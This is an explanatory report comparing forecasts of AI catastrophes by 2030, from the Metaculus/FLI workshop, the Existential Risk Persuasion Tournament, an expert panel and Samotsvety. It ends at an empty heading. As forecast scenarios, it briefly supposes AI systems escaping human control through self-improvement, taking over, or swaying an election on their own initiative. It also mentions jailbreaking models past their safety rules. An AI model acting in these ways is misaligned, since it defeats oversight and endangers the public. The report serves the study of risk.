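# Expert probabilities of a global AI catastrophe and of a moderate one by 2030, and why they differ

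## What did forecasters mean by a global and a moderate AI catastrophe?

Estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by a given date vary a great deal with the kind of catastrophe. Participants in a spring 2023 workshop put the chance of a "global catastrophe" from AI by 2030, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity, at 2%. They put the chance of a "moderate AI catastrophe" by the same date at 80%. Much of the difference depends on what the two terms mean.

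### The workshop behind the figures

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran the two-day workshop. Metaculus is an online platform that collects probability forecasts and scores them once the outcome is known. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, and it had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of leading AI systems. The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded both organisations, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*.

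*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the workshop's results. The organisers wanted to find the policies that would most reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin) from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. They began with four stories about the world in 2030. In the first, society has halted AI at roughly the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, partly because of some minor disasters. In the second, a multinational body controls a single, arguably superintelligent system. In the third, companies and governments hand over decisions to AI until the human population starts to fall, and hardly anyone understands why. In the fourth, people lose control of a self-improving system in 2029 and humanity is extinct by 2030.

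Experts then named the developments that would push the world towards each story. The organisers used the twenty or so most important developments to identify US policies and agreements between AI companies that might matter, and wrote forecasting questions about them. Around 20 people took part, in teams that mixed technical AI experts, policy experts and at least one Metaculus Pro Forecaster, whom the platform picks for their accuracy. On average, five or six people answered each question.

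Aldred warned that the workshop's forecasts are not fully authoritative and have "low to moderate resilience", meaning that the forecasters might well change their probabilities if they learned more or thought for longer. The forecasts came from a handful of people who had two days to cover many questions. People who accept an invitation to a workshop on reducing AI risk may also worry about AI more than their colleagues do, and outsiders cannot check this because Aldred does not list the participants.

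### Some forecasting terms

Both figures are medians, the middle answer in a group of forecasts. Suppose five people put the chance of some event at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 20%. Their median is 2%, but their average is about 5.5% because the one high answer pulls it up. Organisers often prefer the median for this reason. However, a median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. Five people who all said 2% would have the same median, and Aldred does not give the spread of answers for either catastrophe question. A median is also not very stable in such a small group. If someone at 0.5% had replaced the person at 20%, the median in this example would have dropped to 0.5%.

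Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, because people who read the same question differently are in effect forecasting different things. Metaculus once asked whether Russia would order a general mobilisation by January 1, 2023. Russia ordered a partial one, which the rules had not adequately allowed for, so Metaculus could not resolve the question as either yes or no.

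A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. The standard way to ask is in pairs, and Metaculus uses the weather to explain it: if it rains today, will it rain tomorrow, and if it does not rain today, will it rain tomorrow? Only the forecast whose assumption comes true gets a score. Most of the workshop's questions took this form. One concerned AI agents, programs that let a language model plan and carry out tasks, and whether they would begin to improve their own software. Participants said 90% if no policy restricted the interface through which such programs call a model, and 67% if a policy did. They also gave such a policy a 7% chance by 2027. Weighting each conditional forecast by the chance of its assumption yields an overall probability:

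0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90% ≈ 88%

The sum is only approximate when the inputs are medians, which may not be exactly consistent with each other. The 2% and the 80% are overall probabilities that already account for whatever policies the participants expected.

The literature on AI risk usually distinguishes superforecasters from domain experts. The word "superforecaster" comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community's research arm sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, a white paper for the forecasting company Good Judgment, uses it for people who routinely placed in the top 2% for accuracy. Superforecasters are generalists, while domain experts are chosen for a study because they know about AI or its dangers, whether or not their forecasts have ever been scored.

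In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for a tournament on existential risk. Neither group is an obvious authority on a disaster without precedent. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, points out that the superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on short-range political and economic questions. There is little evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. She and the institute also suggest that experts may be more prone to groupthink.

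Metaculus' Pro Forecasters are more like the superforecasters. Every current Pro has forecast on at least 176 resolved questions and has ranked, by Metaculus' estimate, in the top 0.1% of the platform's forecasters, though the Pros of 2023 may have been different people. The workshop pooled their answers with those of the experts. If the two groups disagreed about the chance of a global catastrophe, as such groups often do, the pooled figure of 2% would not show it.

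### A global catastrophe: more than a tenth of humanity

Aldred defines a global catastrophe caused by AI as one that kills more than 10% of the global population. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world population at 8 billion in 2023, so the threshold was about 800 million deaths that year. It is about 820 million using the bureau's projection of 8.2 billion people for July 2026.

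Very few events in history have come near that share. The table compares the threshold with earlier disasters and converts each share into deaths in a world of 8 billion people. The shares for the wars, the 1918 influenza and the plagues come from Robinson Meyer's 2016 *Atlantic* article, *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely*. The COVID-19 row uses the World Health Organization's estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

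| Event | Share of humanity killed | Same share of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, 2020–2021 | about 0.2% | 15 million |
| First World War | about 1% | 80 million |
| Second World War | about 3% | 240 million |
| Influenza of 1918 | 2.5% to 5% | 200 to 400 million |
| Threshold for a global catastrophe | 10% | 800 million |
| Black Death, 1340s | more than 10% | more than 800 million |
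| Plague of Justinian, 541–542 | 13% to 17% | 1.0 to 1.4 billion |

An AI disaster would therefore have to kill more than fifty times as many people as COVID-19 did in its first two years, and over three times as large a share of the population as the Second World War did. No event in the twentieth century meets that threshold. Even together, the First World War and the influenza that followed killed about 6% of humanity.

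The 10% threshold predates the current debate about AI. The Global Challenges Foundation and the Global Priorities Project used it in a 2016 report on catastrophic risks of every kind, and it has since become common in forecasting questions. The 2022 tournament used it, as did the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's latest results on the subject. The tournament and the panel also required the deaths to occur within five years, a condition the workshop left out. The omission makes little difference for a 2030 deadline, because the whole forecast covered only about seven years.

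A catastrophe on this scale could leave more than 7 billion people alive, whereas the 2022 tournament counted an event as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 survived. The workshop's 2% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, although the organisers were more interested in that risk. Extinction would also cross the 10% threshold, so a forecaster's probability of extinction could not be higher than their probability of a global catastrophe.

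The phrase "caused by AI" is less precise than the number of deaths. Aldred does not say whether AI would count as the cause if a terrorist group used a chatbot to help design a virus, or if two governments started a nuclear war because an automated system misread a radar signal. Question writers can handle such cases with a "but for" test, under which a technology is responsible if the deaths would not have happened without it. In the 2022 tournament's question on nuclear weapons, for instance, deaths from famine in the nuclear winter after a war would count along with deaths from the explosions. A forecaster who applies a test this broad to AI should give a higher probability than one who considers only a machine acting on its own.

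### A moderate catastrophe: a statement from a senior official

The moderate AI catastrophe has a very different definition, which Aldred gives in a footnote. It is a disaster, or several disasters within 30 days of each other, that leads at least one senior official of a P5 country to express concern in public. The P5 are the permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The official can be a national security adviser, a secretary of state, a foreign minister, another member of the cabinet or the head of state.

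Aldred does not separately define the first term, "disaster", or set a minimum number of deaths or financial loss. The footnote doesn't mention AI either. Only the event's name links it to AI, so it is unclear how large a part an AI system must play. The 30-day clause broadens the definition further, because several incidents that would attract little notice individually can qualify together. For example, a month of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals' computers might qualify even if no single attack made the national news.

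The statement has to respond to the disaster, so a president's speech about the long-term dangers of AI would not meet the definition. The official only has to express concern in public, and on a plain reading a few sentences at a press conference would be enough. The government does not have to pass a law, open an inquiry or do anything else.

The list of offices is also broad. The five cabinets have roughly a hundred members or more, and one of them is enough. In Britain most cabinet ministers hold the title of secretary of state, so the transport or health secretary would qualify just as the foreign secretary would. Members of parliament and the heads of most agencies do not count. The restriction to the P5 makes the definition narrower, because a disaster in India or Germany counts only if it worries a minister in the US, Britain, France, Russia or China.

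One of the workshop's stories shows how few deaths such an event could involve. In it, a terrorist cell uses a language model to break into email accounts and cameras, gathers compromising material on politicians in several countries and fabricates more. Many of the politicians resign. Several people take their own lives, and one is assassinated. Aldred does not label the episode a moderate catastrophe, but at least one minister in the five countries would almost certainly comment on it.

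Other forecasters define a smaller AI disaster by the damage it causes. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel about an event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in losses. An event can meet either this definition or the workshop's without meeting the other. A cyberattack that costs $1 billion and alarms the US treasury secretary would be a moderate catastrophe by the workshop's definition but fall far short of the institute's threshold. If a faulty AI system killed 60 people in Brazil and no P5 official remarked on it, the event would meet the institute's threshold but would not be a moderate catastrophe by the workshop's definition.

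The workshop defined a global catastrophe by the number of deaths and a moderate one by the political reaction, so the two differ in kind as well as size. Nearly every global catastrophe would also be a moderate one, because a disaster that killed 800 million people would almost certainly draw a statement from some surviving official. The 80% therefore already includes nearly all of the 2%, and adding the two would count the same events twice.

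### What "by 2030" can mean

The deadline is also ambiguous, because "by 2030" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. Metaculus now advises question writers to use "before" instead of "by", and under its rules "before 2010" means before midnight on January 1, 2010. On that reading, the workshop's forecasts cover events only through the end of 2029. The summary of results from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel uses "by" in the other sense, shortening a question about events "before the end of 2050" to "by 2050". Aldred does not say which meaning the workshop participants had in mind.

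The extra year makes only a small difference. The results were published in mid-May 2023, about 6.6 years before the early deadline and 7.6 years before the late one. If the participants meant the early date, and if the danger were the same in every year, one more year would raise the 2% to about 2.3% and the 80% to about 84%. If the danger grows as AI becomes more capable, as many forecasters expect, the final year would add somewhat more. The choice of deadline cannot explain the fortyfold difference between the two forecasts, because both have the same deadline.

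### The missing explanation

Aldred reports the two medians without explaining the gap between them. The only reasoning given nearby is about policy. Participants often argued that a moderate catastrophe could serve as a warning shot, a smaller disaster that alerts people to the danger of a larger one, and they thought US limits on computing power for AI training would be more likely after such an event. This may partly explain the gap, but nobody at the workshop seems to have offered it as an explanation.

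Four things could explain the gap between the two probabilities. First, the two kinds of catastrophe are measured differently, and a minister can voice concern about a disaster that kills nobody. Second, very large disasters are much rarer than small ones, whatever their source. Third, the forecasts only ran to 2030, and AI systems capable enough to kill hundreds of millions of people might not exist by then, or might not have the means to do it. Fourth, governments and companies might respond to smaller disasters in ways that prevent a global one.

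## What probability do other groups give to AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030?

The workshop's 2% is higher than most other forecasts of the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute used nearly the same definition and deadline in two larger exercises, a tournament about half a year before the workshop and a panel of AI experts three years after it. No group's median forecast in either was above 1%.

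### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but she also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the question about an AI catastrophe, so she probably swapped the two numbers. The experts came from several fields, including AI, biology and nuclear weapons. Thirty AI experts answered the question.

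Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, describes the design in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered anything from public annoyance to human extinction. The forecasting then took place in four stages:

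1. Everyone forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to discuss the questions with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

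Participants also had to explain their answers in writing, and the explanations came to more than five million words. One participant, in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics.

The organisers paid for good forecasts. This is difficult when the outcome is decades away, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted the others' answers best got the highest scores. The organisers also gave prizes for good explanations.

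The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. The median AI expert put it at 0.35%, or about 1 in 290. The superforecasters' median rose to 0.73% for 2050 and 2.13% for 2100, while the experts' rose to 5% and 12%. The relative gap was largest for 2030, with the experts' median 35 times the superforecasters', compared with less than six times for 2100.

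Hadshar also reports separate figures for the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores. The median for 2030 was 0.001% among these 16 superforecasters and 0.03% among the five experts, so the people who best understood what others believed tended to be less worried. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

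The case for treating the lower figures as more accurate is weak. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are also a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts with each other. Five experts is a very small sample. Some evidence suggests that people with good reciprocal scores make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows yet whether the same is true over decades.

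Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. On the narrower question of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2030, the median superforecaster said 0.0001%, or one in a million, but data the institute shared under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* show that one superforecaster's first forecast was 21.9%. Karger and colleagues report that, over four months of discussion, neither superforecasters nor experts materially changed the other group's views.

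*The Extinction Tournament*, Astral Codex Ten's blog post on the results, quotes criticism of the tournament by Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters. McCluskey saw only a small fraction of the participants, but noticed nobody among them with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought that 59 questions left too little time for the central disagreements about AI. This is a reason to be careful with the label "AI expert", but it does not show whether better-qualified experts would have raised or lowered the median.

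### The expert panel's forecasts in 2026

The institute's newer project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same group of people about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, not all of whom answer every survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 took part in August and September 2025: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. The institute put the same questions to 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

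In the panel's ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" and requested separate forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

The median expert gave a probability of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The 1% figure is still fairly low for a world in which machines can do nearly everything as well as the best people. One possible reason is that AI might reach that level only shortly before 2030.

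Both figures are conditional forecasts, and the panel has not given a simple answer about how likely each scenario is. In 2025, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality, as a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) explains. This is a prediction about other people's opinions, and a critic persuaded the institute to stop presenting it as a plain probability. It can still serve for a rough illustration. Suppose that an expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, treated everything else as slow progress and agreed with both medians:

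0.23 × 1% + 0.77 × 0.08% ≈ 0.3%

Allowing for a world between the two scenarios would raise the result somewhat. But even an expert certain of rapid progress would reach only 1%, half the workshop's figure.

### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus' own long-running questions about this threshold ask about 2100, so they can only be compared with the workshop indirectly. One, Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asks about a fall of that size within any five years, from any cause. In August 2025 the community's forecast was 35%, with 398 forecasters. A second question, from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, asks whether such a catastrophe would be due to AI if one occurred. In June 2026 the answer was 25%, with 468 forecasters. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2100:

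0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9%

The calculation combines forecasts made ten months apart by groups that may only partly overlap. The forecasters also disagree widely. When *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* cited the second question, the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

If the 9% were spread evenly over the rest of the century, about 0.5% would fall before the end of 2030. This is only a rough guide, because there is no particular reason to think the risk is even. A Metaculus user who expects the most dangerous period to come soon could accept the 9% and still give a probability of 2% or more by then.

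The closest market with the right deadline is Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. Its price in March 2025 implied a 5% chance. Manifold uses play money, and apparently only seven people had traded, so one trader could have set the price. The market also requires only half as many deaths as the 10% threshold, but they must all happen within three months.

Some widely reported figures for 2030 concern much smaller disasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A million deaths counted as a catastrophe, as did a financial loss of $100 billion with no deaths.

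### The estimates side by side

The table includes the reciprocal-scoring groups as "best predictors". The Metaculus row shows the product of the two forecasts.

| Date | Group | Forecasters | Deaths required | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–Oct 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | 88 | >10% within 5 years | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| June–Oct 2022 | Best predictors among them | 16 | same | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
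| June–Oct 2022 | Tournament AI experts | 30 | same | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| June–Oct 2022 | Best predictors among them | 5 | same | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Spring 2023 | Metaculus and Future of Life Institute workshop | 5 or 6 on average | >10%, no time limit | **2%** | – | – |
| March 2025 | Manifold traders | about 7 | >5% within 3 months | 5% | – | – |
| Aug 2025 and June 2026 | Metaculus community | 398 and 468 | at least 10% within 5 years | – | – | about 9% |
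| May–June 2026 | Expert panel, slow progress | from a panel of 339 | >10% within 5 years | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| May–June 2026 | Expert panel, rapid progress | from a panel of 339 | same | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The workshop's median of 2% is 200 times the median of the tournament's superforecasters and nearly six times that of its AI experts. It is twice the 2026 panel's median under rapid progress and 25 times its median under slow progress. Only the Manifold market has a higher figure for 2030, and that market is tiny and poor evidence. If the workshop's 2% is too high, the real gap between the probabilities of a global catastrophe and a moderate one is wider than fortyfold, unless the 80% for a moderate catastrophe is too high by a similar factor.

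### Why the workshop's figure is higher

The workshop's forecast differs from the 2026 panel's partly because it covered a longer period, about seven years to the end of 2030 rather than about four and a half. Dividing each forecast by its length gives roughly 0.3% a year for the workshop and 0.2% a year for the panel under rapid progress, so the two are closer than they look. If most of the danger lies at the end of the decade, the longer period explains less of the difference. Forecast length also can't explain the tournament's low figures, because its participants were looking slightly further ahead than the workshop's.

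The choice of participants probably matters more. In the tournament, two groups given the same question and definition differed by a factor of 35. One reason may be that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These figures come from a passage of the tournament's report quoted in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Another commenter there put the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

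The workshop may have attracted worried people in the same way, and the Pro Forecasters on its teams would not necessarily have corrected for this. One low answer among six hardly moves the median, which is halfway between the third and fourth answers. Not every skilled forecaster would have given a low answer, either. Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with a strong record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. That is more than ten times the superforecasters' 2.13% in the tournament, though the two figures are for different events.

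The 2% is unreliable because there were so few forecasters, but their small number makes it no more likely to be too high than too low. Suppose a quarter of a large population of experts would answer 2% or more, so that the true median is lower. If an organiser picks five of them at random, the median of the five will be 2% or more whenever at least three come from that quarter, which has about a 10% chance of happening. If the participants were already more worried than average, a high median would not require such luck.

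The mood of spring 2023 may also have contributed to the difference. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute's open letter was in the news. Astral Codex Ten reports that Metaculus' estimate of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. If the tournament's AI experts had raised their forecast for 2030 by the same factor, they would have reached about 0.9%, still less than half of the workshop's figure. But they might not have raised it at all. When the tournament's organizers went back to a few of its forecasters in May 2023, the month Aldred published the workshop's results, most did not want to change their answers.

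Metaculus' estimate has since fallen back to about 9%, although AI has become far more capable. Its forecast for a catastrophe from any cause fell only from 38% in 2023 to 35% in 2025, so the AI estimate fell mostly because forecasters now attribute a smaller share of the risk to AI. This fits the idea that worry was unusually high in 2023, at least among Metaculus users, but it could also mean that different people are now answering the questions.

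Differences in wording seem to explain less. The workshop's vague "caused by AI" may have covered more kinds of disaster than the 2026 panel's "directly caused by AI". But the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2030 from all causes at 0.85%, including 0.5% for nuclear weapons. Even if they had attributed every such catastrophe to AI, their estimate would have been below 2%.

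The way people express small probabilities may be more important. Every probability in Aldred's report is a whole percentage except one, 8.5%. If participants were thinking in whole percentages, the smallest answer they could give above zero was 1%, a hundred times the tournament superforecasters' median. People who thought the event extremely unlikely could then have given nearly the same answer as people who thought it merely unlikely. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's own figures might be too high or too low. The workshop's participants had much less time than the tournament's to decide whether they meant 2%, 0.2% or 0.02%.

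## What probability do forecasters give to smaller AI disasters?

Several groups have forecast AI disasters that would be very serious but kill far less than a tenth of humanity. Their questions count an event only if it exceeds a harm threshold, measured in deaths or money lost. The thresholds for deaths range from 50 to more than a million. Most of the questions accept either measure, so an event can often qualify without killing anyone.

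### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The Forecasting Research Institute used the lowest death threshold in the expert panel's survey of May and June 2026. It asked how likely an AI-driven event was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%.

The superforecasters gave this smaller disaster a higher probability than the experts did. In the 2022 tournament, their median for a global catastrophe by 2030 had been a thirty-fifth of the AI experts'. The two exercises did not have the same participants, but the reversal suggests that superforecasters expect AI to kill dozens of people at some point but doubt that it will kill hundreds of millions.

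An event would probably meet the threshold much more easily through deaths than through financial losses. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. By contrast, all the cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025, comprising thousands of separate crimes, cost nearly $21 billion, about a fifth of the $100 billion threshold.

Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous and AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. People could disagree about whether some deaths are "AI-driven", for example if an army uses software to suggest targets and an officer approves each strike.

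The 62% and the 80% are not directly comparable because the 2050 deadline is twenty years later than the workshop's. The institute also reports that experts and superforecasters both gave the event a 50% chance of happening by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. It says the 50% assumes the event happens at all, but does not repeat this condition for the 25%.

The condition almost certainly applies to both figures. If it applied only to the 50%, the experts' overall probability would be 25% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, which would mean that the danger falls sharply after 2031, just as AI becomes more capable. The panel has answered other questions in the conditional format. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts first gave the probability that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work)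 would exist before 2100. They then gave the dates by which they were 25%, 50% and 75% sure it would exist, assuming that it arrived.

On this reading, the overall probability by 2031 is a quarter of the probability by 2050:

Experts: 0.25 × 62% ≈ 16%

Superforecasters: 0.25 × 70% ≈ 18%

Even if the condition did not apply and the true figure were 25%, it would be less than a third of the workshop's 80%.

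### Ten thousand deaths or $10 billion

Another set of forecasts dates from April and May 2023, the same spring as the workshop. The Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration to learn why superforecasters and AI experts had disagreed so much in its tournament. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

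For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues put together two groups of 11 people. The skeptic group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned group had AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers expected this group to give more than a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. They found many of its members through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

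The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The two groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side in which they had to summarise each other's views. Both groups became good at summarising the other's views, but this made little difference to their forecasts. The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

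Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for events before 2030 that would change people's minds about the longer-term danger, and turned the best into forecasting questions. One was about a "warning shot", defined as an AI disaster that causes more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage within three days. The median concerned participant gave this a 17% chance by 2030, and the median skeptic gave it 3%.

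The workshop's participants probably had a less damaging event in mind when they gave 80% than the disaster to which the concerned group gave 17% by 2030. The two groups made their forecasts at almost the same time, and the organisers had picked the concerned group partly because its members were worried about AI. To give 80% to a disaster of the same size, the workshop's participants would have had to be far more worried than that group, and their 2% for a global catastrophe suggests that they were not.

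The two groups also disagreed less about a warning shot than about larger disasters. For a warning shot, the concerned group's median was about six times the skeptics'. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. For an existential catastrophe, the concerned group's final median was more than 160 times the skeptics'. The size of the disaster may explain only part of this pattern, because the deadlines also differ, but the pattern matches the 2026 panel's results, in which experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about an event with 50 deaths.

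Participants also forecast the probability that a larger AI disaster would follow a smaller one within three years. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage, and the second had to kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $10 billion in damage. In forecasts that took about ten minutes, the concerned group's median was 9% and the skeptics' was 0.2%. When the same participants spent about an hour on the question, the medians were 5% and 0.25%.

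Any second disaster that met these conditions would also be large enough, or almost exactly large enough, to count as an ordinary warning shot. Dividing the quick forecasts for the two questions therefore suggests that the concerned group expected a disaster to be part of a worsening series roughly half the time (9% out of 17%), and the skeptics roughly one time in fifteen (0.2% out of 3%). Skeptics tended to think that society would respond well to early signs of harm.

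The concerned group's estimate nearly halved between the quick forecast and the longer one. People may simply have thought harder about how many things had to happen. The organisers also clarified the rules for the longer version, and their clarifications excluded some events that a quick reader might have counted:

- The disaster must be one that would not have happened, or would not have been as large, without advances in AI since 2022. More than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would have to agree on this.
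- Drone attacks in Ukraine would not count, because similar violence could have happened without AI. A terrorist attack with a biological weapon would count if AI had made the weapon much more dangerous.
- Damage means economic damage of the kind a hurricane causes. A fall in share prices does not count.

The last rule matters a great deal. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap AI model in early 2025 reduced the value of technology companies by about $1 trillion. That is a hundred times the $10 billion threshold, but few people would call it a disaster.

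Two more of the quick forecasts concerned harm by 2030. The first was that AI would play a part in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks, and that a cyberattack of any kind, with or without AI, would kill or injure at least 100 people. The concerned group gave this a 20% probability and the skeptics 10%. The second was that an AI system would change or heavily influence the result of a democratic election on its own initiative. The medians were 2% for the concerned group and 0.3% for the skeptics.

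All of these figures come from 11 people on each side, and most reflect ten minutes' thought. A difference between 17% and 20% therefore means very little, though one between 17% and 80% is much too large to dismiss on those grounds.

### An epidemic that kills 100,000 people

The three-day limit suits a cyberattack better than a disease, because an engineered virus might kill very few people in its first few days and a great many over the following year. In a separate study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the probability, for the single year 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how that probability would change if large language models acquired certain abilities.

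The median expert initially put the probability of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, whether or not AI contributes to it. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of problems that come up in laboratory experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers on this subject.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, found that OpenAI's o3 model was already as good as the top team by April 2025. If the experts stand by their conditional forecasts, their estimate for 2028 should now be closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. However, people often revise a conditional forecast when the condition comes true. The experts might decide that the test is a worse guide to danger than they had supposed,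 since troubleshooting an experiment on paper is only one of the things a terrorist would need to do.

A probability for one year looks small beside the others in this section. Suppose the chance were 1.5% in each of the five years from 2026 to 2030, and independent from year to year:

1 − (1 − 0.015)⁵ ≈ 7%

At 0.3% a year, the total over five years would be 1.5%. The difference of five to six percentage points is a rough measure of the danger AI would add. This assumes the danger is the same every year, which the experts did not say.

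The experts also thought precautions would greatly reduce the risk. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The estimate therefore depends almost as much on the precautions governments and companies take as on what AI can do.

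### A million deaths in one year

Samotsvety, the forecasting group whose estimate of an AI takeover was unusually high, considered a still larger disaster in October 2024. Its members estimated the chance that each of various dangers would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. For comparison, the group estimated that the war in Ukraine had killed about 200,000 people in two years, a tenth of that rate.

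The combined forecast for AI was 10%, compared with 23% for war and 22% for natural pandemics. The categories overlap, so a biological weapon that AI invents and an army uses in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war.

Six members gave a figure for AI: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group combined them using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very high answers less influence than an ordinary average does, and gives answers close to zero more. An ordinary average of the six answers would be about 17%, and the median 13%. The choice of method matters, but much less than the disagreement between members. One forecaster admitted to going back and forth between 0.2% and 20%.

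Another forecaster set out the reasoning behind an estimate. It begins with a 40% chance of artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within ten years. If it arrives, the chance of a million deaths is 70%, and if it does not, the chance is 20%:

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

The forecaster counted AI misuse, AI takeovers, and wars in which AI is an important weapon. Someone who counted only accidents and rogue systems could agree with the forecaster about the arrival of superintelligence and still reach a much lower total. Nearly a third of the forecaster's total comes from scenarios without superintelligence.

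Samotsvety's 10% forecast covers the ten years to 2034. If the risk is spread evenly over that period, the probability by the end of 2030 is about 6%. It is lower if superintelligence is the main source of danger and arrives late in the decade or after it.

### The MIT study of 272 experts

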